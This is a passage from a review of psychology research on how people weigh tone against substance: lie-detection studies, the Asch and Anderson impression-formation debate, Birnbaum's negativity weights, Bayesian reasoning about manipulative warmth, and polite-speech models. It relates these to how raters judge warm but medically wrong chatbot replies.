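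Zuckerman and colleagues tested part of this idea. They asked 60 students to describe someone they liked, someone they disliked, someone they dominated and someone they submitted to. Each student described each person three times, in varying order: once truthfully, once concealing the feeling and once as if the feeling were the opposite. Nine judges worked through recordings of all 720 descriptions in five forms over about six weeks. In some recordings, an electronic filter made the words unintelligible but preserved most of the expressive qualities of the voice.

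The judges classified the speaker in each recording as truthful, concealing or deceiving, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The table's figures for combined channels are averages across the four kinds of person described.

| What the judges saw or heard | Proportion correct |
|---|---|
| Face only | .38 |
| Tone of voice only | .41 |
| Face and tone of voice | .47 |
| Words and tone of voice | .50 |
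| Face, words and tone of voice | .52 |

Judges gave three more correct answers in every hundred from the voice than from the face, a small but statistically reliable difference. When students pretended to feel the opposite of what they felt, their real liking or dislike also showed very little. On a nine-point scale, judges who heard only the tone rated the speaker's liking for the liked person 0.14 points higher than for the disliked one, and the gap from the face alone was 0.03. The gaps for dominance were larger, at 0.53 from the tone and 0.29 from the face.

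The study compared the voice with the face, not with words, so it can't show that a listener should believe the voice over the words when they conflict. In the table, adding words to the tone of voice raised accuracy by about .08, nearly three times the voice's advantage over the face, even though words are supposedly the easiest thing to control. Noller suggests that people catch deception partly by comparing what someone says with how they say it.

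Listeners seemed to shift their attention from the face to the tone of voice when the speaker was deceiving, as the theory predicts. Judgments of the full recordings correlated .15 with judgments of the tone alone when the speaker was truthful and .26 when the speaker was deceiving. For the face alone, the correlation fell from .23 to .19. Zuckerman and colleagues suspect that the listeners, who knew that any description might be a lie, discounted honest faces as well as dishonest ones.

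How much a speaker's face or voice unintentionally reveals also depends on what the speaker thinks others can perceive. In a 1976 experiment that Noller describes, some people spoke face to face and others over an intercom while a camera recorded them. Judges detected lies best when they could see the faces of the people on the intercom. People normally control their facial expressions well, but these speakers had apparently monitored their voices and forgotten about their faces. By the same logic, tone becomes a less trustworthy guide to what speakers feel when they know others are judging it.

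### Young children and the literal message

Rose (2025), in *The Power of Nonverbal Communication (good and bad)*, describes a game in which an adult tells a small child not to hug them, while the adult's voice, face and outstretched arms invite a hug. The child laughs and runs up. According to Rose, even a two-year-old understands the joke, but the child may be responding to the face and arms as well as the voice.

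When only the voice contradicts the words, young children tend to follow the words. In *Children's Understanding of Emotion in Speech*, Morton and Trehub (2001) asked 165 people (children aged four to ten and adults) whether a speaker was happy or sad. In the conflicting recordings, the speaker might describe a happy event in a sad voice. Four-year-olds judged almost entirely by the event and adults by the voice, and the shift between those ages was gradual.

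The children took longer to answer when the words and tone of voice conflicted, so they had registered both. In further experiments, with 20 and 60 participants, children correctly named the emotion in a voice when the words were in a foreign language or filtered out. Children could therefore recognize the emotion in a voice without basing their answers on it when the words conflicted, which suggests that we can infer little about how much weight a judge will give a cue from the judge's ability to identify it.

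Studies by Bugental and colleagues suggest that children may react to whichever part of a contradictory message is unpleasant, rather than simply trusting the words. Noller reports that when only a smile contradicted a critical remark, adults took the message as neutral and children took it as negative. In another of these studies, a negative tone cancelled positive words for children. Reliance on words could explain the first result but not the second, so an experiment needs to test both kind words in an unkind voice and the reverse to tell the two explanations apart.

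### When there is no voice

In an email, the words carry the tone as well as the substance. The writer chooses the words of "I'm so sorry, that sounds miserable" just as they choose those of the false claim "ibuprofen is fine with warfarin", and can revise either one before sending it. The warning on one website in Lapakko's sample, that people who write emails must do all the work with 7% of the resources, doesn't account for this.

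The main reason for trusting tone over words is that speakers may struggle to keep feelings such as irritation out of their voices, and this doesn't apply to written text. A sympathetic sentence is no harder to fake than the medical claim beside it, since anyone can type one while feeling nothing and a language model can produce one as easily as a dosage. Warmth in writing could still go with accuracy for other reasons, but someone would have to show that for the particular writers or models in question. Readers may still apply habits from conversation to a chatbot's replies, but experiments with recorded voices can't show whether they do.

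The conflict in reply A also differs in kind from the one in these experiments. When a speaker says "honey" with contempt, the word and the tone express incompatible attitudes, and listeners can hear that something is wrong. Sympathy and bad medical advice are compatible, because a kind person may know nothing about warfarin. Argyle's viewers found mixed performances insincere and confusing, but a patient who doesn't know about the interaction has no reason to find reply A either, since it is warm and answers the question.

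## How people combine inconsistent traits into one impression

Written descriptions can be contradictory too, as when a reference describes someone as helpful but evasive. Since the 1940s, psychologists have used lists of such adjectives to study how people combine separate facts about a person into one judgment. Because these experiments involve no voice or face, they are closer to reading a chatbot's reply than studies of contradictory words and voices are.

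Two explanations have long competed. Solomon Asch thought that traits change each other's meaning, so that warmth in a schemer means something different from warmth in an honest person. Norman Anderson thought that each trait has a fixed value and a weight, and that people average the values. If the weights are fixed too, a kind manner helps a bad reply as much as a good one, and a single trade-off rate between tone and substance can describe the judge. If Asch is right, kindness may help much less when the advice is dangerous, or even count against the writer.

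### Changing one word in a list

Asch (1946), in *Forming Impressions of Personality*, read college students a list of seven traits belonging to one person. Six of the traits were always the same: intelligent, skilful, industrious, determined, practical and cautious. The other, in the middle of the list, was "warm" for 90 students and "cold" for 76. The students wrote a short sketch of the person, then went through pairs of opposite traits and chose the one in each pair that suited the person better.

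That one word changed many of the students' judgements of the person. Of the students who heard "warm", 91% thought the person was generous, while most who heard "cold" thought the opposite. The groups also disagreed about the person's happiness, humour and popularity, but they gave similar answers about reliability, honesty and strength. Asch took this similarity as evidence against a simple halo, in which one pleasant fact makes everything else look better.

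When Asch replaced "warm" and "cold" with "polite" and "blunt", the difference in students' impressions was much smaller. The new pair is closer to tone, but only 19 students heard one word and 26 the other.

Asch's best evidence that traits change meaning came from putting the same word in different lists. When "warm" appeared with vain, shrewd, unscrupulous, shallow and envious, most students thought the warmth was insincere, and one explained that the person seemed to "appear warm rather than really to be warm". When "cold" appeared with sincere, conscientious, helpful and modest, it could mean "somewhat formal in manner". When Asch asked for synonyms of "strong", students who had just heard "kind, wise, honest" offered words like courageous and helpful, while those who had heard "cruel, shrewd, unscrupulous" offered ruthless and overbearing.

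The synonyms are suggestive, but a student who already dislikes the cruel person might choose a nastier word for any of that person's traits. Asch reported no statistical tests and relied heavily on selected comments.

In *Forming Impressions of Personality*, a preregistered replication that shares its title with Asch's paper, Nauts and colleagues (2014) repeated three of Asch's experiments online with 1,023 participants. They measured how favourable each written sketch was by subtracting the number of negative words from the number of positive ones. The average was 3.24 for the warm person and 1.77 for the cold one. Changing "polite" to "blunt" had no detectable effect.

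The replication of Asch's experiment found no sign that warmth matters more than ability in our impressions of people, though textbooks often cite the experiment as proof that it does. Only 19.5% of participants who saw the "warm" list ranked warmth as the most important trait, while 55.3% chose intelligence. In the lists where Asch had put "warm" or "cold" among different traits, under 8% ranked it first. Nauts and colleagues point out that Asch argued that a trait's importance depends on the others, and never said that warmth always comes first.

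The rankings are weak evidence because people may not know which traits influenced them, as the lie-detection research showed with eye contact. Even accurate rankings couldn't settle the dispute with Anderson. Warmth could drop in the rankings because it means something different in a vain person, or because it means the same thing and gets less weight. The result for "polite" and "blunt" also may not hold in person, since reading that someone is blunt is much less unpleasant than having them be blunt with you.

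### Anderson's averaging rule

Anderson's rule is

impression = (*w*₀*s*₀ + Σ*w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ) / (*w*₀ + Σ*w*ᵢ).

Each trait has a value, *s*ᵢ, which is how good or bad it is for the judgment at hand, and a weight, *w*ᵢ, which is how much it matters. The initial impression, which is what the judge would think of a person before learning anything about them, also has a value, *s*₀, and a weight, *w*₀. Noventa, Massidda and Vidotto (2010), in *Initial conditions in the averaging cognitive model*, note that researchers have no general rule for handling *s*₀ and *w*₀.

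Suppose a judge averages a person's traits with an initial impression of 5 on a ten-point scale, giving each a weight of 1. A person with one trait worth 8 gets (5 + 8)/2 = 6.5, and a person with two such traits gets (5 + 8 + 8)/3 = 7. The second trait improves the impression because the neutral starting point now counts for less. But if the second trait is worth only 6, the impression falls from 6.5 to 6.3. If people added up good points instead, a mildly good trait could only help. According to *The Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions* (Birnbaum, 1974), experiments that vary the number of traits favour averaging over adding.

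To test the rule, an experimenter can combine every trait in one set with every trait in another and plot the ratings, with one set along the horizontal axis and a separate line for each trait in the other. If the weights are constant, replacing trait *a*₁ with *a*₂ changes the impression by

*w*_A(*a*₂ − *a*₁) / (*w*₀ + *w*_A + *w*_B).

This expression doesn't include the value of the other trait, so the change is the same on every line and the lines are parallel. If a trait's weight depends on which trait it is, the total in the denominator varies between pairs and the lines are generally not parallel.

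According to the parallelism theorem in *Information Integration Theory* (Anderson, 2016), plotted ratings form parallel lines if people combine traits additively and their ratings are a linear measure of what they think. Parallel lines support both premises. Anderson reports them for people described by pairs of traits, even when participants wrote a paragraph about the person before rating them, which should have given the traits every chance to interact. Anderson concludes that each adjective kept a constant value, and that people are mistaken when they feel that one trait has changed the meaning of another.

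That conclusion is too strong. Suppose two traits are worth 8 and 4, and each moves a quarter of the way towards the other when they describe the same person. Their values become 7 and 5, but the average is still 6. If every pair behaved like this, all the meanings would change and the lines would stay parallel. Birnbaum is more careful, and says only that parallel lines rule out *nonlinear* changes in the traits' values when they are combined.

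### When people discount the odd one out

People sometimes ignore a trait. Asch ended one list of capable-sounding traits with "evasive". Some students gave it little weight or left it out, while others said they had to start their impression again.

In 1965, Anderson and Ann Jacobson tested when people discount a trait that clashes with others. They described people with sets of three adjectives in which one clashed with the other two. They told some participants that all the words were accurate and equally important, and others that the words might deserve different weights or that one of them might not apply. Averaging the adjectives with equal weights predicted impressions fairly well when participants had been told to trust every word. The clashing adjective lost weight mainly when the instructions gave people a reason to doubt it.

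Discounting a trait and changing its meaning can produce the same rating. For example, ignoring the initial impression, a person with two traits worth 8 and one worth 2 has an average rating of 6. If the judge halves the weight of the bad trait, the rating rises to (8 + 8 + 1)/2.5 = 6.8. It also rises to 6.8 if the judge keeps the weights equal but reads the bad trait more charitably, as worth 4.4. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to measure what the trait means to the judge when it appears alongside the others, or see how its effect varies across many combinations.

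The position of the odd word also matters. In an experiment in *Forming Impressions of Personality*, Asch read the same six traits in opposite orders. The person seemed able but flawed when "intelligent" came first and "envious" last, and more of a problem when the order was reversed. *Differential influence of information in an impression-formation task with binary intermittent responding* (1970) describes two experiments in which students said after each word whether they liked the person. In most sets, the latest word had more influence than the earlier ones. An experimenter who always puts the odd trait last could therefore mistake an order effect for discounting, or miss real discounting.

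Inconsistency alone doesn't seem to make people dislike someone. *Open-Minded Midwifes, Literate Butchers, and Greedy Hooligans* (Schubert, Körner and colleagues, 2017) reports six experiments that separated how positive a description was from how well it fitted a stereotype. For example, "open-minded" and "caring" are both compliments, but only "caring" fits the usual idea of a midwife. The mismatch had no effect on how much people liked the person when the descriptions were strongly positive or negative, and a slight effect when they were more neutral. These mismatches are much milder than describing someone as both honest and deceitful, so the result may not hold for outright contradictions.

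### Birnbaum's diverging lines

In Birnbaum's first experiment, 300 students rated how much they would like a person described by two adjectives, on a scale from 1 ("dislike very very much") to 9 ("like very very much"), with 5 as neutral. Birnbaum used three sets of adjective pairs and had 100 students rate each set. Each set paired five adjectives with five others, and both groups ranged from very bad traits, such as cruel or phony, to very good ones, such as honest or sincere.

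In all three sets, improving one trait raised the rating much more when the other trait was good than when it was bad. Nearly nine in ten students showed this pattern individually.

Birnbaum then fitted an average in which each level of trait could have its own weight.

| | Worst | Low | Middle | High | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1.49 | 3.02 | 5.24 | 6.48 | 7.83 |
| Weight | 1.92 | 1.18 | .67 | .73 | .90 |

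For a person with the worst trait and the best one, the weighted average is

(1.92 × 1.49 + .90 × 7.83) / (1.92 + .90) = 3.5.

With equal weights it would be 4.7. The person therefore goes from being nearly neutral to being somewhere between "dislike" and "dislike slightly".

The same numbers show why the lines diverge. If someone has the worst trait, changing their other trait from worst to best raises the impression from 1.5 to 3.5, a gain of 2.0 points. If they have the best trait, the same change raises it from 3.5 to 7.8, a gain of 4.3. With equal weights, the gain would be 3.2 in both cases. The exact weights are uncertain because Birnbaum fitted ten numbers to only 15 average ratings, but the divergence is clear in the ratings themselves.

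As with the lens model, a good overall fit can hide errors about mixed cases. The divergence accounted for only about 5% of the variance in the average ratings, even though it moved the rating of the most conflicted pair by more than a point on a nine-point scale.

### Could the rating scale be to blame?

Diverging lines show that at least one premise of the parallelism theorem is false, but not which one. People may combine traits by adding them but use the rating scale unevenly. If they bunch their ratings at the bottom of the scale, the same improvement will look smaller in a disliked person than in a liked one. Birnbaum found that stretching the lower end of the scale made the lines almost parallel. Some measurement theorists argued that whenever such a correction works, researchers should attribute the divergence to the scale and conclude that people are adding.

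Birnbaum also had students rate dislike instead of liking, use 20 categories, draw lines, or choose a pair of equally good adjectives that matched the person. The lines on the graph diverged with every method. A quirk of one scale is therefore unlikely to explain the divergence, but all the methods could conceivably share a distortion.

The fourth experiment addressed that possibility by having 195 students rate how much more they would like one person than another, instead of rating one person at a time. Each person was described by two adjectives. One comparison was between someone malicious and understanding and someone loyal and understanding. Another was between someone malicious and obnoxious and someone loyal and obnoxious. In both cases, the only change is from malicious to loyal.

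If people add up traits, that change makes the same difference to both impressions, so students should give the two comparisons the same rating even if they use the scale unevenly. Instead, on a scale where 5 meant liking both people equally, the average rating was 7.58 when the shared trait was "understanding" and 6.37 when it was "obnoxious". Across four such tests, 170 students gave more answers in the direction of the earlier divergence, and only 12 gave more in the opposite direction.

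The argument still assumes that people give a higher rating when they feel a larger difference, but this is a very small assumption. Doubts about the bad trait's accuracy can't explain the results, because Birnbaum told the students that the adjectives were equally accurate and important. Constant weights therefore don't describe how people combine very good and very bad traits.

This doesn't make Asch right, because Anderson's rule allows unequal weights, and Anderson counts the greater importance of negative information among the method's discoveries. The parallel lines in earlier work may partly reflect which traits researchers chose. When Birnbaum looked only at the positive adjectives in the first experiment, the divergence was no longer significant. A reward model might also pass the parallelism test if all the replies it scored were reasonably good.

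Some of Birnbaum's pairs look more like what Asch described. Students usually preferred a self-confident person to a shy one, but they liked a self-confident, malicious person less than a shy, malicious one, perhaps because the confident one seemed more likely to act on the malice. In a follow-up, 130 more students preferred "aggressive and honest" to "hesitant and honest", but "hesitant and rude" to "aggressive and rude". Constant weights can't produce this reversal, and no correction to the rating scale can remove it. Birnbaum suggests that an active trait can work like an adverb, strengthening whatever trait accompanies it. If confidence works this way in advice, a firm tone would help a correct reply and hurt one the judge knows is dangerous.

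### Why bad traits might weigh more

*Distributional Theories of Impression Formation* (Mellers, Richards and Birnbaum, 1992) reviews several explanations for the extra weight on bad traits. One is that people pay more attention to extreme information. Birnbaum's weights give this some support, because the best trait gets more weight than the middle one. But the worst trait gets more than twice the weight of the best, though it is only slightly further from neutral (3.5 points against 2.8). Another explanation is that bad traits stand out because they are rarer, since most people we meet aren't cruel.

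Birnbaum proposed that a trait's weight depends on its rank within a pair. The worse trait gets more weight, so an average trait would count heavily beside an excellent one and lightly beside a terrible one. An account based on rarity or extremity would instead attach the weight to the trait itself. Birnbaum found that the rank-based account fitted the data slightly better with fewer adjustable numbers, but couldn't rule out weights that belonged to the traits.

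Another possibility is that bad traits predict more precisely how much we will like someone. We might like or dislike an intelligent person, but hardly anyone likes a cruel one. Mellers and colleagues tested this by asking 135 students to imagine 100 people with a given trait and say how many they would dislike very much, dislike, feel neutral about, like or like very much. The students' answers were less spread out for bad traits than for good ones.

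According to the theory, a judge combines two traits by picking the level of liking at which rating the person too high, given the bad trait, is as likely as rating them too low, given the good one. If the spreads are symmetrical, the result is an average in which each trait's weight is one divided by its standard deviation. The estimated standard deviations were .71 for the worst traits and 1.09 for the best, so the worst should get about 1.5 times as much weight. In Birnbaum's first experiment, the ratio was 2.1. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different models, but it suggests that spread explains part of the effect and perhaps not all of it.

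People may give the worse trait more weight because trusting a malicious person can do more harm than avoiding a kind one. This may be sensible even if both errors are equally likely. For a patient on warfarin, wrongly following advice to take ibuprofen is also worse than checking with a pharmacist unnecessarily. But someone who gives extra weight to bad advice for this reason is responding to the risk, and needn't have a general tendency to focus on the negative.

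### Morality and ability

John Skowronski and Donal Carlston argued in the 1980s that a behaviour's effect on an impression depends on how diagnostic it is, meaning how well it separates one kind of person from another. Dishonest people behave honestly much of the time, but honest people seldom steal. Suppose 95% of honest people and 60% of dishonest people would return a lost wallet. An honest person is then only about 1.6 times as likely as a dishonest one to return it, while a dishonest person is eight times as likely as an honest one to keep it, so an observer has good reason to give the bad act more weight.

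For ability, the pattern should reverse, because a good chess player may lose when tired but a poor one will rarely beat a grandmaster. Mellers and colleagues describe an experiment by Skowronski and Carlston in which people credited someone with high ability after one good performance and one bad one, as they did after two good ones. This also fits the idea of spread, if good performances leave less doubt about ability than bad ones do.

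This makes it hard to predict how people will react to a mixed reply from a chatbot. A reader who treats the false claim about ibuprofen as a lapse in ability may forgive it after seeing the chatbot answer something difficult, but one who sees it as indifference to the patient's safety may not. Judging the source is also different from judging the advice, because a dangerous answer is still dangerous when it comes from a brilliant pharmacist.

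Newer experiments have cast doubt on how general these asymmetries are. In *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm*, Jørgensen, Bäckström and Björklund (2017) asked Swedish students to imagine they had just moved into a neighbourhood. The students learned about eight neighbours, one everyday act at a time, and updated a 0-to-100 rating of each. A warm act might be helping an old lady who had fallen, and a cold one dropping a friend who had developed a drinking problem.

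In the experiment on warmth, with 72 students, ratings of the mostly warm neighbours rose by 19.0 points and ratings of the mostly cold ones fell by 22.1, but the difference in size wasn't statistically significant. In the experiment on competence, with 96 students, ratings changed by 18.3 points for competent neighbours and 19.8 for incompetent ones. In a third experiment, which mixed the two kinds of information, ratings changed more for warm neighbours (18.0 points) than for cold ones (12.9).

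Jørgensen and colleagues also asked students how likely each neighbour was to do various warm and cold things in future. In the experiment on warmth alone, students thought a warm neighbour was 34.9 points more likely to do something warm than something cold, while a cold neighbour was only 10.5 points more likely to do something cold. They took this to mean that the warm acts had more influence. But students may expect most people to be fairly nice. If they would have given an unknown neighbour a 12-point lean towards warmth, then the warm and cold acts shifted their predictions about equally. The experiment had no neutral neighbour for comparison, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

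The asymmetries were probably missing partly because the behaviours were mild. Skowronski and Carlston's materials included someone who murdered his grandmother and dumped her body in a river, which is clear evidence of bad character. Another team found in 1993 that people gave extra weight to bad information when the behaviours were extreme, but not when they were moderate. The method may also have contributed, because the computer displayed each neighbour's previous rating as the starting point for the next one, which could have discouraged large changes.

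So researchers shouldn't assume that people will give bad information about twice the weight of good information, as Birnbaum's students did with the most extreme traits. A small factual error in a reply may be more like a mildly bad trait, such as being unhelpful, than an extreme one, such as being malicious. This is another reason to vary the size of the error in experiments on tone and substance, since people may give substance more weight as errors become more serious.

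### Explaining a contradiction away

A rating measures how much people like someone with contradictory traits, but not how they reconcile those traits. Asch returned to this question in 1984 with Henri Zukier. They gave people pairs of traits that seemed to conflict and asked them to describe someone who had both. People usually came up with a story that explained how both traits fit the same person, and seldom just reported a mixture.

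People often reconciled two inconsistent traits by treating one as outward and the other as inner. Someone both sociable and lonely might be good company at parties but miserable underneath. People reconciled other pairs in different ways. A strict and kind person might be strict for someone's own good, a brilliant and foolish person might be clever at work but bad with money, and a dependent person might be hostile because they resent being dependent.

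In a 1946 experiment, Asch had 52 students form separate impressions of two people, one intelligent, industrious and impulsive, the other critical, stubborn and envious. He then told them that all six traits belonged to one person. Thirty-two said they had trouble combining the traits, compared with 9 of the 24 students who had heard all six together from the start. One student reconciled the traits by assigning the first three to "the business half of the man" and the rest to his social life.

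The split between outward and inner qualities fits tone and substance especially well. Students who heard that a cold person was also sincere and helpful could decide that the coldness was only on the surface, and a patient could excuse reply B's curtness in the same way. When the person was warm but unscrupulous, students took the warmth for an act. But both groups of students knew about the conflicting traits, whereas a patient who hasn't heard of the drug interaction sees no contradiction in reply A.

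Asch and Zukier also asked people to describe the person, which encourages them to look for a coherent story. A rater with a minute to choose between two replies may not look for one, and a rater who finds one might still give the same score as someone who averages the traits.

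## What a gap between manner and conduct says about motive

When Asch's students thought an unscrupulous person's warmth was fake, they were guessing at a motive. Such a guess can make a kind manner count against someone, rather than just cancel the credit it earns. If people who intend harm are especially likely to be charming, then charm that accompanies a harmful act is a reason to think the harm was intended, and the person would have looked better being rude. A judge who scores replies as *aT* + *bS*, where *T* is tone, *S* is substance and neither weight is negative, can't reason this way, because better tone never lowers the score.

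### Three kinds of shop assistant

A patient on warfarin asks a shop assistant whether the shop's own ibuprofen is safe to take. A nurse in the queue, who knows the right answer, hears the assistant's reply and wonders whether the assistant means well. Suppose there are three kinds of assistant. Well-meaning ones want to help and are usually warm, blunt ones want to help just as much but are usually curt, and manipulative ones mainly want the sale.

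| Kind of assistant | Share of assistants | Gives harmful advice | Warm when the advice is safe | Warm when the advice is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning | 60% | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| Blunt | 30% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Manipulative | 10% | 60% | 50% | 90% |

Well-meaning and blunt assistants who give harmful advice don't know it is harmful, so their tone doesn't change. Manipulative assistants become more charming when they have something to hide.

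To apply Bayes' rule to a warm, harmful answer, the nurse multiplies the share of each kind of assistant by its chance of giving harmful advice and its chance of being warm when it does. That gives .027 for well-meaning assistants, .0015 for blunt ones and .054 for manipulative ones. Blunt assistants also mean well, so the chance of good intent is the sum of the first two figures divided by the sum of all three, or 35%. The same method works for the other cases.

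| | Warm | Curt |
|---|---|---|
| Safe advice | 96% | 94% |
| Harmful advice | 35% | 73% |

Warmth slightly improves the nurse's opinion of an assistant who gives safe advice and badly damages it when the advice is harmful. In general, warmth is evidence of good intent when people who mean well would be warm more often in that situation than people who don't. Well-meaning and blunt assistants together are warm 63% of the time, while manipulative ones are warm 50% of the time when their advice is safe and 90% when it is harmful.

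The reversal depends on manipulative assistants saving their warmth for harmful advice. If they were warm 90% of the time whatever they advised, warmth would count against an assistant whether its advice was harmful or not. What the nurse should conclude also depends on how common honest mistakes are. If honest assistants got the answer wrong 20% of the time instead of 5%, a warm assistant who gave harmful advice would have a 68% chance of meaning well.

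The patient, who doesn't know which answer is right, learns almost nothing about motive from the tone. The patient's estimate of the chance that the assistant means well starts at 90%, then falls to 89% if the assistant is warm or rises to 93% if it is curt.

### Flattery and suspicion

People who are pleasant to their superiors and unpleasant to their subordinates behave much like the manipulative assistant. *The slime effect* (Vonk, 1998) reports five experiments on how others see them. In two, participants judged such a person extremely dislikeable and slimy, though averaging the pleasant and unpleasant acts would have given a more moderate rating. In another, pleasantness towards a superior made participants suspect an ulterior motive, and unpleasantness towards a subordinate confirmed the suspicion.

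A very low rating could mean that the flattery counted against the person, as in the calculation, or that participants ignored it and judged only the unkind acts. Comparing the flatterer with someone who is unkind to everybody can separate these explanations, because the flattery counted against the flatterer only if participants liked the flatterer less than the other person.

For single acts, the effect looks more like discounting. In *Differential evaluations of likeable and dislikeable behaviours enacted towards superiors and subordinates* (1999), Vonk asked 129 people to rate 20 behaviours. They gave less credit for kind acts towards superiors, which makes sense if both friendly and self-serving people are kind to superiors. Moderately unkind acts seemed worse when the target was a subordinate, but extremely unkind ones seemed equally bad whoever the target was. People apparently used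 the target to interpret ambiguous acts, but didn't need to when an act was bad enough.

People seem to suspect others' motives easily. In *The slime effect*, participants noticed the pattern of "licking upward-kicking downward" however much time they had to process the information. They also saw it where it didn't exist, overestimating how nice a person had been to superiors. Ham and Vonk (2011), in *Impressions of impression management*, argue that people may infer ulterior motives as spontaneously as they infer traits. Someone who reads that John volunteered to help paint his boss's house might think "ingratiating" as readily as "helpful".

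Flattery tends to work on the person who receives it even when it is insincere, while onlookers are more inclined to see it as a strategy. A hired rater comparing replies to somebody else's question is an onlooker, and may therefore trust the sympathy in reply A less than the patient who receives it would.

People often take behaviour at face value unless they have a reason for suspicion. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) describes a tendency to infer someone's lasting character from behaviour that the situation fully explains. Carleton College has demonstrated this to its students for over 20 years with an essay for or against school vouchers. Most people conclude that the writer believes the essay's position, even though an instructor assigned it.

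In the 1990s, Steven Fein and colleagues found that people are less likely to conclude that behavior reflects character when they suspect ulterior motives. Suspicious people thought harder about the possible causes of what someone did, but would still draw a strong conclusion once further information made the alternatives less plausible. This is milder than the reaction to Vonk's flatterers, perhaps because suspicion alone leaves several explanations open, while seeing someone mistreat a subordinate rules out most of them.

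### Why people dislike hypocrites

Someone who condemns cheating and then cheats can also mislead people about their character, though through a moral claim rather than a pleasant tone of voice. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) argue in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that people resent this false signal more than the inconsistency.

The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes five studies. In one, 619 participants read about four situations, such as a student cheating on a take-home chemistry exam. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the wrongdoing, but only when they didn't know how that character behaved. Another study found that condemning an act improved a person's reputation more than denying having done it. Participants therefore had a lower opinion of someone who illegally downloaded music after condemning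 the practice than of someone who did so and lied about it.

The most informative study was about people who condemn something but admit that they sometimes do it themselves. Their words and conduct still conflict, but they aren't misleading anyone. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing without condemning it. In a further study, confessing to an unrelated but equally serious offence did not earn forgiveness, which suggests that the first kind of admission didn't help just by making the person seem frank.

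False signals may not be the only reason people see hypocrisy. *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy*, by O'Connor, Effron and Lucas, discusses an alternative theory that people see it whenever someone enjoys moral benefits they don't deserve. Private charity could then seem hypocritical if it lets a wrongdoer feel better than they should. On either theory, people are judging why someone put on a good front.

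### Does any mismatch count against someone?

People may also dislike mismatches that have nothing to do with deception. Weisbuch, Ambady and colleagues (2010), in *On Being Consistent*, filmed 40 first-year university students getting to know a stranger for three minutes. One group of raters read transcripts of short clips, another watched the clips without sound, and both rated how happy or sad each student seemed. A third group watched with sound and rated how much they liked the student. The more the transcript ratings differed from the silent-video ratings, the less likeable the student seemed (*r* = −.34).

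They repeated the study with 49 medical students interviewing an actress who played a patient with Crohn's disease. This time the raters judged how concerned each student was about the patient, and the correlation between mismatch and liking was −.33. Whether the words or the non-verbal behaviour were more positive made no significant difference in either study. But with samples this small, the true correlations could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly −.6, and the studies could easily have missed a real difference between the two kinds of mismatch.

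Giving extra weight to bad information could produce the same result. The lower of two scores equals their average minus half the gap between them. A rater who gave more weight to the less pleasant channel, as Birnbaum's students did with the worse of two traits, would therefore like mismatched people less without noticing the mismatch or wondering about motives.

Mismatches were also common. Students' words and non-verbal behaviour were essentially uncorrelated in both studies (.01 and −.08), though most of the students were presumably sincere. If well-meaning people send mixed signals this often, a mixed signal alone is weak evidence of manipulation.

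*Subjective consistency increases trust* (Nowak, Biesaga and colleagues, 2023) gives better evidence that mismatch itself matters. In the study, 50 people rated single words for how pleasant and trustworthy they were, 122 others rated how well the words in 64 adjective-noun pairs fitted together, and another 106 rated how far they would trust the person each pair described. Fit predicted trust beyond what the separate words could explain. A pair such as "slim cook" fits poorly but doesn't suggest fraud, so a penalty for it can't come from suspicion of a hidden motive. It may come from unpredictability, since it is hard to trust people when you can't tell what they will do next.

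In their six experiments, Schubert and colleagues found almost no such penalty for liking, so the penalty may apply mostly to trust. Nowak and colleagues suggest that a pleasant outcome reduces the penalty when someone behaves unexpectedly well, as when a thief returns a stolen wallet.

### Harsh people who help

In the calculation, a curt assistant who gives safe advice has a 94% chance of meaning well, slightly lower than a warm one. The difference is small because many honest people are curt. If manipulative people were almost never rude, rudeness would instead be a sign of honesty, which is presumably why some people trust a gruff mechanic.

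There is much less evidence for this case than for false warmth. Some of Asch's students took coldness in a sincere, helpful person to be mere formality. In an experiment with 229 people and a field study with 199, Mölders and Van Quaquebeke found that voters who regarded disrespect as a "necessary evil" in politics judged disrespectful politicians more favourably, even on communion, the dimension that covers warmth. These voters were also more likely to vote for such politicians.

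The studies of politicians show that a harsh manner can improve an impression when people think it serves a purpose. But the politicians were attacking opponents, and someone who enjoys seeing a rival insulted may not enjoy being snapped at by a pharmacist. The studies also didn't pair rudeness with clearly helpful conduct, so they can't show how much goodwill a curt but correct adviser keeps.

### Working back from polite words

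A friend reads you a terrible poem and asks what you thought. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, treat your answer as a trade between being informative and being kind, and treat your friend as someone who knows that you are making it. In the simpler form of their model, a speaker gives each possible remark the score

*U* = φ ln P(truth | remark) + (1 − φ) E(value | remark) − cost.

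P(truth | remark) is the probability that a listener who took the remark literally would give to the poem's true quality. E(value | remark) is how good that listener would expect the poem to be, which stands for how pleased they would feel. The weight φ runs from 0 for a speaker who cares only about kindness to 1 for one who cares only about information, and longer remarks lose more points. The speaker picks each remark with probability proportional to e^(α*U*), where *U* is the remark's score and a larger α makes low-scoring remarks less likely.

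The listener then reasons backwards about the poem and the speaker together:

P(truth, φ | remark) ∝ P(remark | truth, φ) × P(truth) × P(φ).

In an invented example, a poem is either bad (worth 0) or excellent (worth 3), and the speaker can call it only "terrible" or "amazing". A listener who takes either word literally becomes 95% sure that it is right. φ is .9 for a frank speaker and .1 for a kind one. With α at 1 and no penalty for using either word, the frank speaker calls a bad poem amazing 8% of the time and the kind speaker 89%.

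If the listener starts out undecided about both the poem and the speaker, hearing "amazing" makes them only 66% sure that the poem is excellent, because the speaker may be giving false praise out of kindness. Hearing "terrible" makes them 90% sure that the poem is bad, because kindness can't explain false criticism. It also cuts the chance that the speaker is kind from 50% to 15%.

"Ibuprofen is fine" is also what a patient in pain hopes to hear. If the patient thinks the writer of reply A wants above all to comfort them, they should trust the good news less. A wish to please can't explain the "no" in reply B.

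In the full model, the speaker also has a self-presentation goal, which is to make the listener believe that the speaker holds a particular balance of honesty and kindness. Yoon and colleagues tested the model with 202 people, who chose what a speaker trying to be informative, kind or both would say about performances worth zero to three hearts. The options were "it was" or "it wasn't" followed by "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When the speaker was trying to be both, participants tended to choose indirect descriptions of bad performances, such as "it wasn't terrible".

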